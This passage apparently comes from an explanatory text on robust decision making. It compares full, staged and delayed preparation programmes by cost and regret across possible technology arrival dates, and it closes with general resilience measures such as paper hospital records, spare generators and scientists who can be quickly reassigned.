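| Full programme now | 40 (0) | 50 (0) | 70 (50) | 50 |
| Staged programme | 60 (20) | 55 (5) | 35 (15) | 20 |
| Wait | 100 (60) | 80 (30) | 20 (0) | 60 |

The staged programme isn't the best choice for any of the three dates, so a government that planned for a single date would never pick it. But it is never more than 20 billion worse than the best choice, while each of the others is at least 50 billion worse for at least one date.

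The table also shows that a government can choose between the full and staged programmes without a precise forecast of when the technology will arrive. If 2040 has a 30% chance, the full programme has a lower average cost only when the chance of 2060 is below about 28%. Forecasters who disagree about whether that chance is 40% or 70% can therefore still agree that the staged programme is better.

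The result depends on the futures in the table. Suppose the table also included an arrival in 2028, before the second stage can begin, with costs of 60 for the full programme, 130 for the staged one and 140 for waiting. The staged programme's largest regret would rise to 70, and the full programme, whose largest regret is 50, would become the safest choice. Anyone who can add or remove an extreme future can change the recommended policy, so analysts should publish the full table with it. Money is also a poor measure of permanent losses, such as human extinction.

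Robust decision making doesn't detect discontinuities, and analysts can't test a policy against a technology missing from their model, but they can vary the effects they test it against. A hospital's paper records and spare generators would help after a solar storm or an attack by AI or ordinary criminals. Scientists whom a government can quickly move to a new subject would be useful against a new pathogen or weapon. Such measures cost money every year and may protect less well than measures designed for a particular threat, but a government can start on them before anyone knows what the threat will be.
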